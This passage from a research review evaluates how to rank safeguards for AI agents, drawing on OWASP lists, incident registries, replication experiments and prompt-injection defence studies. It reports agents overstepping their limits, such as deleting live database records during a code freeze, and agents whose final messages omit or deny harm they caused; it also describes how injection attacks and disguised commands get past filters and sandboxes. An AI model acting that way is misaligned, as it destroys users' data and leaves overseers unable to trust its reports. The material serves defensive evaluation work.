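| 6 | Memory poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts later tasks | Google's Gemini |
| 7 | Insecure messages between agents | An attacker forges or alters them | none |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One error spreads through linked agents | none |
| 9 | Exploiting people's trust | A confident explanation persuades someone to approve something harmful | none |
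| 10 | Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose | Replit |

For the four entries without a case, Sotiropoulos's slides give invented scenarios, such as a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant wrongly reports that it passed the policy checks. These scenarios are plausible but are not yet the "lived experience" of early users, which is how Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the risks on the list.

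Their account mentions thousands of comments and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It doesn't mention a vote, a score for each risk or a count of incidents. It also doesn't explain the numbering, so an outsider can't tell whether tool misuse is second because it is common, because it is severe, or because of its place in the draft.

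An agent's own mistake, the most common kind of real harm in Wang and colleagues' collection, could rank second or last on OWASP's list, depending on the wording of the categories. Resilient Cyber quotes OWASP's definition of a rogue agent, the last category, as one that is malicious or compromised. Nobody had compromised the Replit agent. The case is closer to tool misuse, the second category, which covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges and deletes valuable data.

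The list also ranks risks rather than the controls an organisation has to choose from, and the same control often helps against several risks. In Resilient Cyber's summary, OWASP recommends some form of isolation for seven of the ten entries and tighter permissions for five. Ranking controls by those counts would show only how many of the listed risks each one addresses, and isolation would come first partly because the term is so broad.

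### When OWASP checked its votes against incidents

OWASP has a separate list for applications built on language models, whether or not they act as agents. For the third edition, published in August 2026, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with a record of incidents for the first time. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review of the list by the security company Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter.

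The votes and the incident record both ranked disclosure of sensitive information near the top. Both also supported moving "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, from sixth place to third. They differed sharply on two other risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other programs act on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

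OWASP kept prompt injection first in its ranking of LLM risks despite few public incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the same reasoning could explain a low count for any risk that security teams worry about. Testing the explanation would require comparing systems with strong defences against injection to similar systems without them, which a tally of public incidents doesn't do.

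The weights don't obviously put prompt injection first, either. If OWASP had averaged the two rankings, prompt injection would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, since it ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where vote and incidents fully agree, so it would score about 2 and come first. OWASP must have combined something finer than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or put prompt injection first because of its explanation for the low incident count.

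The choice of weights also matters for misinformation, which finished seventh. If practitioners ranked it ninth and it ranked second in the incident data, its average rank is 7.25 with OWASP's weights and 5.5 with equal weights.

The incident record is a weak check because vulnerability databases mostly list flaws that somebody found, and records of this kind in the Agent Incident Registry rarely involved real harm. Prompt injection ranks low in OWASP's record but was the largest cause in the collection by Wang and colleagues, possibly because databases file an incident under the software flaw that let the injected text do damage.

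Even so, OWASP's comparison is an improvement on a vote, because it could have shown that the voters were wrong, and to some extent it did. OWASP (2026) quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, as saying that the project used the evidence to sharpen its priorities. The agent list has had no comparable check.

### Why a framework can account for every incident

Showing that a list of risks or controls covers some well-known incidents is weak support for the list. The test can hardly fail, because the people who run it choose the incidents, decide what each category means and judge whether each incident fits.

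A framework with broad categories is likely to account for most incidents even if it contains no insight. Suppose it has ten categories, each vague enough that a sympathetic reader could fit any given incident into it 30 per cent of the time. At least one category will then fit a given incident 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and the framework will account for every incident in about three out of four reviews of ten incidents. Adding a category such as "rogue agents" raises the odds further.

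The same problem arises when a control's designer also decides which incidents count. Kodathala reports that the gateway blocked nine of nine "in-scope" cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make live agents misbehave. The study has 11 cases, but Kodathala excluded two because they had nothing to do with authorisation. Counting all 11 lowers the rate to 82 per cent. Kodathala also used the same cases to motivate the gateway's design, so it would be expected to block most of them.

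The more informative part of that test was a comparison that could have shown no benefit from identity checks. Kodathala ran the nine cases against a simpler system that checks the purpose of each tool call but not who asked for it. The simpler system blocked four, five fewer than the full system, which suggests that identity checks help against this kind of attack, where strangers give an agent orders.

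A review of incidents can test the recommended controls if someone other than its authors picks the incidents and the authors define their categories beforehand. It should also include cases where a recommended control was in place and the harm happened anyway. Few such cases are available yet, because most reports in the Registry don't cover how any control performed.

### The case for expert lists in the meantime

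An organisation that waits for good data will run its agents without protection for years. Incident records also lag behind new uses. Few people have reported attacks on messages between agents, but until recently few organisations had many agents exchanging messages. A list based only on past incidents would leave that risk out until attacks had caused damage, whereas experts can see in advance how such an attack would work.

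Some of the advice doesn't depend on the ranking either. An agent that can't reach the payroll database can't leak or delete it, wherever prompt injection ranks. This holds whether an attacker has fooled the agent or the agent has simply made a mistake, whereas a filter that looks for injected text doesn't help with the agent's own mistakes. OWASP's list for language models also advises assuming that somebody will fool the model and building the system so that nothing important breaks. Similarly, the Australian Top 4 were sensible controls even though the number attached to them was unreliable.

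The argument supports a list's contents better than its order, and it is weaker for burdensome controls. Limiting an agent's permissions may take an afternoon, but asking a person to approve every action takes time every day. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of approving requests and grant too much access, as they do with phone apps. An expert who ranks approval highly is guessing how attentive people will be, and an experiment could test that guess.

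Commercial interests could also affect the lists, because firms that sell protection against an attack gain when that attack ranks first. OWASP's new sponsors in September 2026 included the security companies F5 and WitnessAI. But much of the advice on permissions can be followed without buying a new product.

Agreement between expert bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people advise several of them. Sotiropoulos wrote the guide to implementing the British government's code of practice on AI security, and that guide is now part of a European standard. A NIST researcher sits on OWASP's review board, and both NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took part in the consultation on the agent list. OWASP and David C of that centre both have good technical reasons to recommend limiting what a system can do, but they also draw on much the same experts and the same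 few famous incidents.

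## What have controlled tests of agent safeguards found?

In controlled tests, limiting what an agent can do has worked better than telling it what not to do. The widest set of tests comes from Wang and colleagues, whose system, ROGUE-AI, turns incident reports into experiments. It rebuilds an incident offline, makes a second version that lacks only the blamed cause, and runs current models on both. If the harm appears only in the first version, the blamed cause can produce it.

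### How ROGUE-AI rebuilds an incident

1. From a checked report, AI agents write down the task, the hazard, the agent's action and the harm.
2. Another agent builds both versions. It uses only facts from the sources, fills gaps with neutral defaults, and may not add pressure or hints.
3. A model from a different company reviews the build. Code checks that the versions differ only in the hazard, and that a deliberately reckless script causes the harm in the first version and can't in the second.
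4. Each model runs three times on each version, and code inspects the files, database rows, payments and sent mail to decide whether harm occurred.

The tests use code to determine whether an agent did harm, because agents' own reports are unreliable. In 77 of the 136 sessions where Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

In the Replit case, a user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken. The agent's instructions include a code freeze, and according to a project file, the test and live versions share one database. Running the tests recreates the table of executives in that database, so an agent that fixes the search and then runs the tests to check its work deletes 1,206 live records.

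Models did this in about half of the sessions, though the rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 of its repeated sessions. Two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, asked for permission because of the freeze.

Researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, compared with at most 1 per cent of the comparison runs.

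Wang and colleagues reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 replications (89 per cent). The five models did so in only 57. The team reproduced the other 39 by trying older and weaker models, giving agents more turns and restoring product details that the reports had left out. Only a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the $441,000 wallet transfer. So nearly all the reported harms are possible, but current models no longer make some of the mistakes. On 63 of the replications, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12 per cent of sessions, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the five.

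The simulations also have faults. In seven replications, the comparison version differs in more than the hazard. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the rebuilt and original versions agreed in only six cases on whether the harm recurred.

### Which warnings work?

The team took the 7 to 11 replications that each model most often got wrong and changed one thing at a time:

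| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note about something else, of the same length as the full warning | 83–98% |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67–100% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A note states the hazard | 58–82% |
| The task names the safe way | 17–60% |
| A note states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

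The notes appeared after every tool output. In the Replit case, the full warning was that the tests drop the live database. Comparison with the neutral note shows that the gain came from the warning's content, not the interruption. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 sessions with the full warning.

The warning is of limited use because someone has to know about the hazard to write it. A company that knows its tests use the live database can instead give them a separate one, which nearly eliminated the harm in the experiments.

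Repeating a rule probably helps little because the agent doesn't recognize that the rule applies. In 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them it had already read a tool output that showed the hazard.

More specific instructions can do better. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and counted actions that went beyond the request. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs, but in none when the request stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Qu and colleagues consider this a flaw in tests that state the permitted scope, because users rarely do. The result also suggests that users could prevent overstepping by adding a paragraph that states the scope.

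### How did the safeguards rank?

Wang and colleagues also ran about half of the replications with safeguards from the incident reports or the makers' fixes. They then wrote variants designed to get round some of them. The table adds up their counts for the five models:

| Safeguard | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm, variant designed to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |
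| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as permitted lists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

Data-flow tracking follows information through the agent's work so that, for example, text from a stranger's web page can't determine where a payment goes. The checks on tool calls often failed because they matched the form of an action, and the variant reached the same result in a different form.

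How a check is set up also matters a lot. In one incident, an outside tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a fingerprint of the tool's description, checked at every call.

The order in the table is less certain than the counts make it look. The 135 sessions with confirmation come from only nine set-ups, each run three times on five models. The safeguards also weren't all tested on the same incidents, and in 51 of the 108 replications the five models did no harm even without a safeguard. Any safeguard tested on one of those would score zero whether or not it worked.

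How much the safeguards reduce task completion is unclear for the same reason. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking and 94 of 234 with no safeguard. But the other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than with no safeguard. Asking for permission is unlikely to help an agent finish, so the tasks run with confirmation were probably easier for those models.

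### Do real people catch the mistakes?

Real people approve much more than the simulated user, which approved only what the task had asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a scripted day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the request, such as reading bank transactions. People who decided on each action as it came up blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven, taking about eight seconds per decision. People who set standing rules beforehand blocked only about 40 per cent, mainly because they chose "ask me" for most categories and then said yes.

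Confirmation might rank lower given these results. The five models did harm in about 25 per cent of ROGUE-AI sessions on average. If reviewers prevented the harm in 60 per cent of those sessions, harm would remain in about 10 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under checks on tool calls. The comparison is rough because Yan's participants had nothing real at stake and some of the excess they allowed was mild. For example, 88 per cent of those approving each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. People might check a request to delete a database more carefully.

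Users can also switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what would happen to the files.

Even so, approval has a large effect in tests with an attacker. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, ran six coding agents on the same model and switched their built-in protections on and off:

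| Protection | Attacks that succeed without it | Attacks that succeed with it | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for approval | 95.6% | 29.2% | lower |
| No network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | down 24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | down 34.0 points |

Blocking network access reduced attack success by 56 points and useful work by about 25 points. Read-only mode reduced attack success by fewer than eight points and useful work by 34, a poor tradeoff for an agent whose job is to write code. Lists of permitted or forbidden commands also reduced successful attacks, with little or no loss of finished work.

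The evidence on how approval affects failures without an attacker comes from comparing products. In tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Three products that were more permissive overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. The products differ in other ways, so approval may not explain the whole gap, but the software around the model clearly matters. In *SNARE* (2026), a related test, that software accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in overstepping and the model for 21 per cent. Wang and colleagues put the model's share at 2 per cent, but they ran almost everything in the same software and varied the incident instead.

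### What happens when the sandbox is removed?

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) assumed that the agent had already gone wrong and tested the safeguards between it and the computer. The cleanest test used disguised versions of commands that the rules should refuse. Jing ran each command with a sandbox and approvals in place, then again with both removed. In 45 of the 88 valid pairs, the command ran only when both safeguards were off, and in none did it run only when they were on. Since nothing else changed, the safeguards must have stopped those 45 commands.

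Jing also measured the effect of adding each layer of protection. Of 117 disguised commands, 115 succeeded with no protection, 51 after adding rules that match the text of commands, 36 after adding further checks and logging, and 9 after adding the sandbox. The last figure comes from a model of the sandbox, but the real one gave a similar overall rate.

The full system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks. The real sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's folder on one disk volume but allowed them on another.

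When Jing told three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, they still permitted 78 per cent of dangerous operations. That figure overstates how often the models went ahead without asking, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an unattended agent would answer its own question. When given the same case five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 49 to 71 per cent of cases.

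Jing's paired test removed the sandbox and the approvals together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Even the measured effect of a single layer depends on how researchers define switching it off. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), switching off one stage of a layered defence changed anywhere from 12 to 674 decisions, depending on the definition.

### Can adding a safeguard make things worse?

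Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a November study, tested three safeguards in combination. A guard checks each action the agent proposes. A sandbox cuts the agent off from the network. Because the sandbox also blocks legitimate uploads, a go-between outside it sends the requests that the guard has approved. The table gives results from their larger experiment of 300 runs:

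| Set-up | Attack runs with harm | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and go-between | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets in the content | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone stopped all the harm but also half the legitimate work. Adding the guard and the go-between restored the work but let some harm back in, because the guard checked where a request was going, not what it contained. An injected instruction could add a secret to an approved upload. The content check caught exact copies of lines from the secrets file but missed the secret value when it appeared on its own.

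The samples are small. Without safeguards, only 12 of the 36 attack runs did any harm, so a safeguard could have prevented harm in at most those 12. Each task ran only twice, on one model, and both failures in the last row come from the same task.

A follow-up with an existing guard and sandbox product found the same pattern, but 12 of its 80 runs produced no score, most likely because the guard's AI judge reached its output limit before giving a verdict. In another part of the study, the researchers' check for leaked secrets found five encoded leaks but missed three others. Such gaps in measurement can make a safeguard look better than it is.

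### Why do fixed tests flatter defences?

Most tests of prompt-injection defences use a fixed list of attacks. A defence can score well by recognising the wording of those attacks, but a real attacker who fails will try something else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using automated search and human testers to adapt their attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

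That could be dismissed as what experts with large budgets can do. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used a much weaker attacker, which learned only whether each attempt had worked and had six rounds to improve. These are their results with an older model, GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Approach | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | filters injected text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
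| ProtectAI | filters injected text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | filters injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard looks best on the fixed test, and DRIFT looks best against the adaptive attacker. The filters still helped against adaptive attacks, 52.4 per cent of which succeeded without any defence. But agents using PIGuard or ProtectAI completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. Filters did worst when the user asked the agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as an online to-do list, where a malicious instruction can look like an ordinary entry.

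Other studies had similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks nearly doubled the average success rate against a set of defences on one small model, from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent and held up against one adaptive attack, but the share of office tasks completed fell by about half, from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent. Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced task completion by at most seven points, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the model and the tasks.

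*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against a persistent attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The content check in Singh and Srinivasa's study was also ordinary code but did leak, so putting the check outside the model isn't enough by itself.

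An adaptive attack that fails to adapt gives little evidence for or against a defence. *RAISED* (2026) tested a new defence with an adaptive attack tool that never found anything to improve on. The paper does not count this as a success and claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

An attacker's success depends on persistence as well as skill. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through the screen. Without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1 per cent, preventing about a quarter of the breaches. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards.

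Newer models resist attacks much better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0 per cent of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

### Do a few safeguards account for most of the reduction?

In these tests, a few safeguards prevented most intrusions. When Jing added safeguards in sequence, matching command text and adding the sandbox accounted for 91 of the 106 successful attacks that all the layers eliminated together, though each safeguard's share could have been different in another order. Cutting off the network nearly eliminated successful attacks in two studies. But which safeguards matter most depends on what the agent is doing.

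Removing the hazard worked best for agents that work on a company's own systems and aren't under attack. Giving the agent a separate test database, or keeping live credentials out of its reach, doesn't rely on anyone noticing a bad request. Having a person confirm deletions and payments is also worthwhile, as long as the requests are rare enough that people read them.

The choice of model may now matter more than any filter for an agent that reads strangers' emails and web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in none of its 138 ROGUE-AI sessions with injected or other untrusted instructions, but in 26 per cent of its sessions without an attacker. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm in 28 per cent of its sessions with untrusted instructions and 29 per cent of those without an attacker. A company using a cheaper model therefore still needs data-flow tracking or limits on where the agent can send information.

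Using a better model didn't solve the problem of malicious add-ons. Each of the five models did harm in 49 to 73 per cent of the sessions where the user had asked for a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval. Because the agent was following the user's request, the most promising safeguard is to check the component itself, as with the fingerprint check that cut harmful sessions from 15 of 16 to none.

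## How could a ranking of agent controls be measured?

Expert ratings don't separate controls well enough to rank them, though they would be the easiest evidence to collect. *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021) asked 30 security practitioners to rate the 20 controls then on the CIS list. The average rating was "effective" or better for all 20. When the practitioners picked up to three favourites each, no control got more than seven votes. They also had a slight tendency to rate controls higher if they thought few organisations used them. Axon and colleagues suggest that people may expect more of a control they haven't yet seen fail.

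No authority collects evidence on security controls and ranks them by it, as Woods and Seymour noted in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. Anyone who wanted to do this for AI agents would have to:

1. define the harm to count
2. count how much agents do, including all the times when nothing goes wrong
3. record which controls were in place, both in harmful runs and in a sample of harmless ones
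4. run the same tasks with each control on and off, alone and in combination
5. weight the results by how common each cause of harm is

A ranking of agent controls needs both experiments, which can measure what a control does to one kind of harm, and records from real use, which can measure how common that kind is.

### Which harm, and per what?

The harm should be something a third party can verify, such as deleted records, money sent to the wrong account or data that reached an outsider. Whoever compiles the ranking also has to choose whether to count events or money. The choice can matter a lot, since email started about half of At-Bay's claims but accounted for under a third of their cost.

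Agents often leave harm out of their final messages, and a safeguard's log is also unreliable. Singh and Srinivasa scored their runs without using the logs. They planted a new fake secret in each run, compared the files before and after, and read what had arrived at two local servers that stood in for outside services. The server showed that an upload contained the secret, while a log would have shown only that the guard approved the upload. Checking the servers also corrected their count of useful work, because in 14 runs the files looked right but the report that the agent was supposed to upload had never arrived.

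One event can also have many victims. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among the 602 candidate records for their registry, and they count a whole attack campaign as one record. A malicious add-on that steals from 1,000 companies would therefore count the same as one deleted folder.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose two agents each cause ten harms in a month:

| | Tasks | Actions per task | Harm per task | Harm per action |
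|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 100,000 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Agent Y | 20,000 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Agent Y is five times as dangerous per task and half as dangerous per action. Harm per task is the better measure for ranking controls, because a control can change the number of actions. For example, an agent that has to ask permission may give up halfway through a job. It would then take fewer actions, and the harm per action could rise even if the control was working. Users decide how many tasks to request, so a control affects that number much less.

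### Why record the harmless runs?

A list of harmful runs can't show whether a control works. A sample of harmless runs fixes this, and it doesn't have to be large. Suppose a company records whether the confirmation step was on in 200 harmful runs and in 1,000 harmless runs picked at random:

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation on | 40 | 500 |
| Confirmation off | 160 | 500 |

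The step was off in 160 of the 200 harmful runs and in 500 of the 1,000 ordinary runs. If it made no difference, it would have been off in about half of the harmful runs too. Because harm is rare, the relative risk is close to (160/40) ÷ (500/500), which is 4. With half of all runs lacking the step, the preventable share is 60 per cent. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study and use it for rare diseases because it doesn't require following a whole population.

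Confounding remains a problem because people may switch confirmation off for long unattended jobs in which the agent can reach everything, and those jobs would be riskier even with confirmation on. The company could compare each harmful run with harmless runs from the same week that had the same model, type of task and permissions. If that reduced the relative risk from 4 to 1.5, the preventable share would fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

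Public records can't support even the simple version of this measurement. Kumar and colleagues' registry includes generative systems that took the harmful action themselves. Among these, the systems that needed a person's approval account for only one attack seen in the wild and one failure without an adversary. The count might be low because approval works, because few people use it, or because nobody reports the failures.

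### Experiments on ordinary networks

Researchers have tried two ways of testing controls on ordinary company networks under laboratory conditions, and both are useful models for agents.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, people try to break into a network that the organisers have prepared. Erola, Axon and colleagues (2021), in *Control effectiveness*, used one at the University of Oxford to study residual risk, the risk an organisation still carries once its controls are in place. Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk*, describe how to turn such exercises into measurements. Participants first answer a questionnaire about their skills. Several teams then attack the same network, and outside experts decide whether each team got in. The share that succeeds is an estimate of the chance that an attack on this network works. The organisers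 can then change one control and repeat the exercise with teams of similar skill.

This gives a complete view of each attack, including the ones that failed. Records of real incidents are less complete, and Di Tizio and colleagues quote a warning that such records may reflect "dim attackers getting caught instead of smart attackers getting through".

Experiments with human attackers are slow and expensive, though. *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (2022) reports 18 sessions, after six pilots, with skilled participants who got $50 each. The researchers counted how often participants broke into services with each defence. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes a larger study in which hackers spent two days trying to steal data from a small business network. For two of its three rounds, 238 people expressed interest and 42 finished,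 20 of them in the comparison group. With about 20 people per group, an experiment would have a good chance of detecting a control's effect only if the control cut the share of successful attackers from 80 per cent to below about 40.

Unlike many criminals, who would move on to an easier target, contestants keep attacking the same one until time runs out. They also often find new flaws themselves, which is rare in real attacks. Di Tizio and colleagues think skilled contestants may be a fair stand-in for well-funded groups that have a reason to persist.

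### Replaying the same attack

In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) replaced the human attackers with a script. They built emulated office networks of three sizes, with the manufacturers' real software running on the firewalls, switches and routers. The scripted attacker starts inside the network with a working password for one machine, then carries out one of four attacks, such as deploying ransomware or stealing files.

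After each attack, AI agents read a report of what had happened, proposed a defence and entered the commands for it. The researchers then ran the identical attack again. They counted a defence as working if a smaller share of the attack's steps succeeded and the compromised machine could still reach both the local network and the internet. Then they reset the network and tried another defence. The best version of their system made 583 attempts, of which 47 per cent worked:

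| Type of defence | Attempts | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Application control | 39 | 82% |
| Hardening individual machines | 341 | 63% |
| Detecting and stopping attacks on the machine | 13 | 54% |
| Firewall rules on the machine itself | 20 | 25% |
| Separating parts of the network | 19 | 16% |
| Inspecting network traffic | 11 | 9% |
| Filtering traffic at network devices | 139 | 6% |

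The last column is the share of attempts that had any effect. It doesn't measure how much risk each type of control removes, because blocking one early step of an attack counts the same as blocking the theft at the end. So the column isn't a ranking of controls, and it doesn't mean that application control is 14 times as good as network filtering.

The 6 per cent mostly reflects bad installation. The AI agents wrote filtering rules that looked correct but put them on the wrong device, or placed them after a rule that had already let the traffic through. When Zhu and colleagues cut coding agents off from the network, attacks that had succeeded 57 per cent of the time almost never succeeded. A ranking should include both how often people set a control up properly and how much harm it prevents when they do. If a control stops 90 per cent of harm but only half of its users configure it correctly,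 it prevents 45 per cent of harm overall. A control that stops 60 per cent prevents more, 57 per cent overall, if 95 per cent of its users configure it correctly.

The 82 per cent is probably too high for real attackers. The agents had read a report of the same attack they would face, so they could forbid the programs it had used, and the scripted attack couldn't switch to new ones. Even so, some of the hardening failed because the attack already had an alternative. For example, disabling one file-search tool didn't help when another program could do the job. Frydman and colleagues say their results don't extend to attackers who adapt, or to Windows machines.

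The study also couldn't rank measures against breaking in, because the attacker was already inside, or defences that only monitor, because the researchers told the agents not to propose them.

The main advantage is low cost. All 1,782 attempts in the study, including those by two simpler versions of the system, cost $464, or about 26 cents each. ROGUE-AI makes the same kind of paired comparison for agents by running each rebuilt incident with and without the cause it was blamed on. A ranking of controls could reuse those incidents, but it would have to test every control on every incident, which Wang and colleagues didn't do.

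### Weighting by cause

An experiment shows what a control does to one kind of harm. Turning this into a share of all harm requires knowing how much of each kind there is. Di Tizio and colleagues write the risk to a network as a sum over types of attack:

risk = sum of (impact × chance of being attacked × chance that the attack succeeds)

Experiments supply only the last factor. The other two have to come from field data, and leaving them out can lead to much worse choices. Di Tizio and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared two ways of choosing which flaws to patch. Patching the hundred or so flaws that criminals had packaged into ready-made attack kits would have reduced the risk from attempted attacks by 40 per cent. Patching by severity score, as the payment card industry recommended, involved more than 10,000 flaws and would have reduced that risk by 4 per cent.

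The same arithmetic works for agents. Suppose experiments found that a confirmation step prevents 90 per cent of the harm that agents do with no attacker and 50 per cent of the harm from prompt injection. An injection filter prevents none of the no-attacker harm and 80 per cent of the injection harm. (These figures are invented.) If 60 per cent of all harm has no attacker, confirmation prevents 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 per cent of the total, and the filter prevents 0.4 × 80 = 32 per cent. Other mixes give other answers:

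| Share of harm with no attacker | Prevented by confirmation | Prevented by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 32% |
| 25% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 58% | 64% |

The order of the two controls reverses when the share of harm that involves no attacker falls below a quarter, even though neither control has changed. Two experts could therefore read the same experiments and publish opposite rankings if one was thinking of coding agents and the other of assistants that read strangers' email.

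In the incident lists from 2026, 42 to 86 per cent of incidents had no attacker, depending on who counted and how, so confirmation would rank first on every list. Undercounting attacks probably doesn't change this. The collection by Wang and colleagues has 62 real harms without an attacker and ten with one. For the share without an attacker to fall to a quarter, there would have to be 186 harms with one, which means the collection would have to include accidents at about 19 times the rate it includes attacks.

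The effect of confirmation is less certain than the mix. The 90 per cent figure assumes an attentive person, but in Yan's experiment people blocked only about 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond the request. With 60 in place of 90, the order reverses at a third instead of a quarter. Confirmation would still come first on every list, but by a smaller margin.

Measuring financial losses would be more likely to change the result. Suppose, in the 60 per cent case, that an injection costs five times as much as an accident because stolen data is harder to recover from than a deleted table. Accidents would then account for only 23 per cent of the cost. The filter would prevent 62 per cent of the cost, and confirmation would prevent 59 per cent.

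### What is a control worth when others are in place?

Controls interact, so their effects don't add up. Practitioners in the study by Axon and colleagues said that some controls depend on each other and others substitute for each other. For example, training staff to report suspicious emails helps only if somebody can act on the reports, while a good firewall partly makes up for badly protected computers.

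Suppose agents do 100 harms with no safeguards, 40 with control A, 50 with control B and 30 with both. The value of each control depends on what came before it:

| Order | Removed by A | Removed by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 60 | 10 |
| B first, then A | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 40 | 30 |

The averages add up to 70, the amount the two controls remove together. This average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. It's a reasonable way to rank controls for a general audience because it doesn't depend on which control comes first.

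The average of 40 would mislead a company that already has B, because adding A would have an effect of only 20. A published ranking should therefore give each control's effect alone and its effect when added to the others, as well as the average.

A control can also have a negative marginal contribution. In Singh and Srinivasa's larger experiment, 12 attack runs did harm with no safeguard, 6 with the guard alone, none with the sandbox alone, and 4 with both plus the go-between that sends approved requests. If you treat the guard and its go-between as one control, it prevents 6 harmful runs when added first but adds 4 when added after the sandbox, for an average of 1 prevented. The sandbox prevents 12 when added first and 2 when added after the guard, for an average of 7. However, the guard also let the agent finish legitimate uploads that the sandbox had blocked, so the ranking needs to include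 finished work as well as harm.

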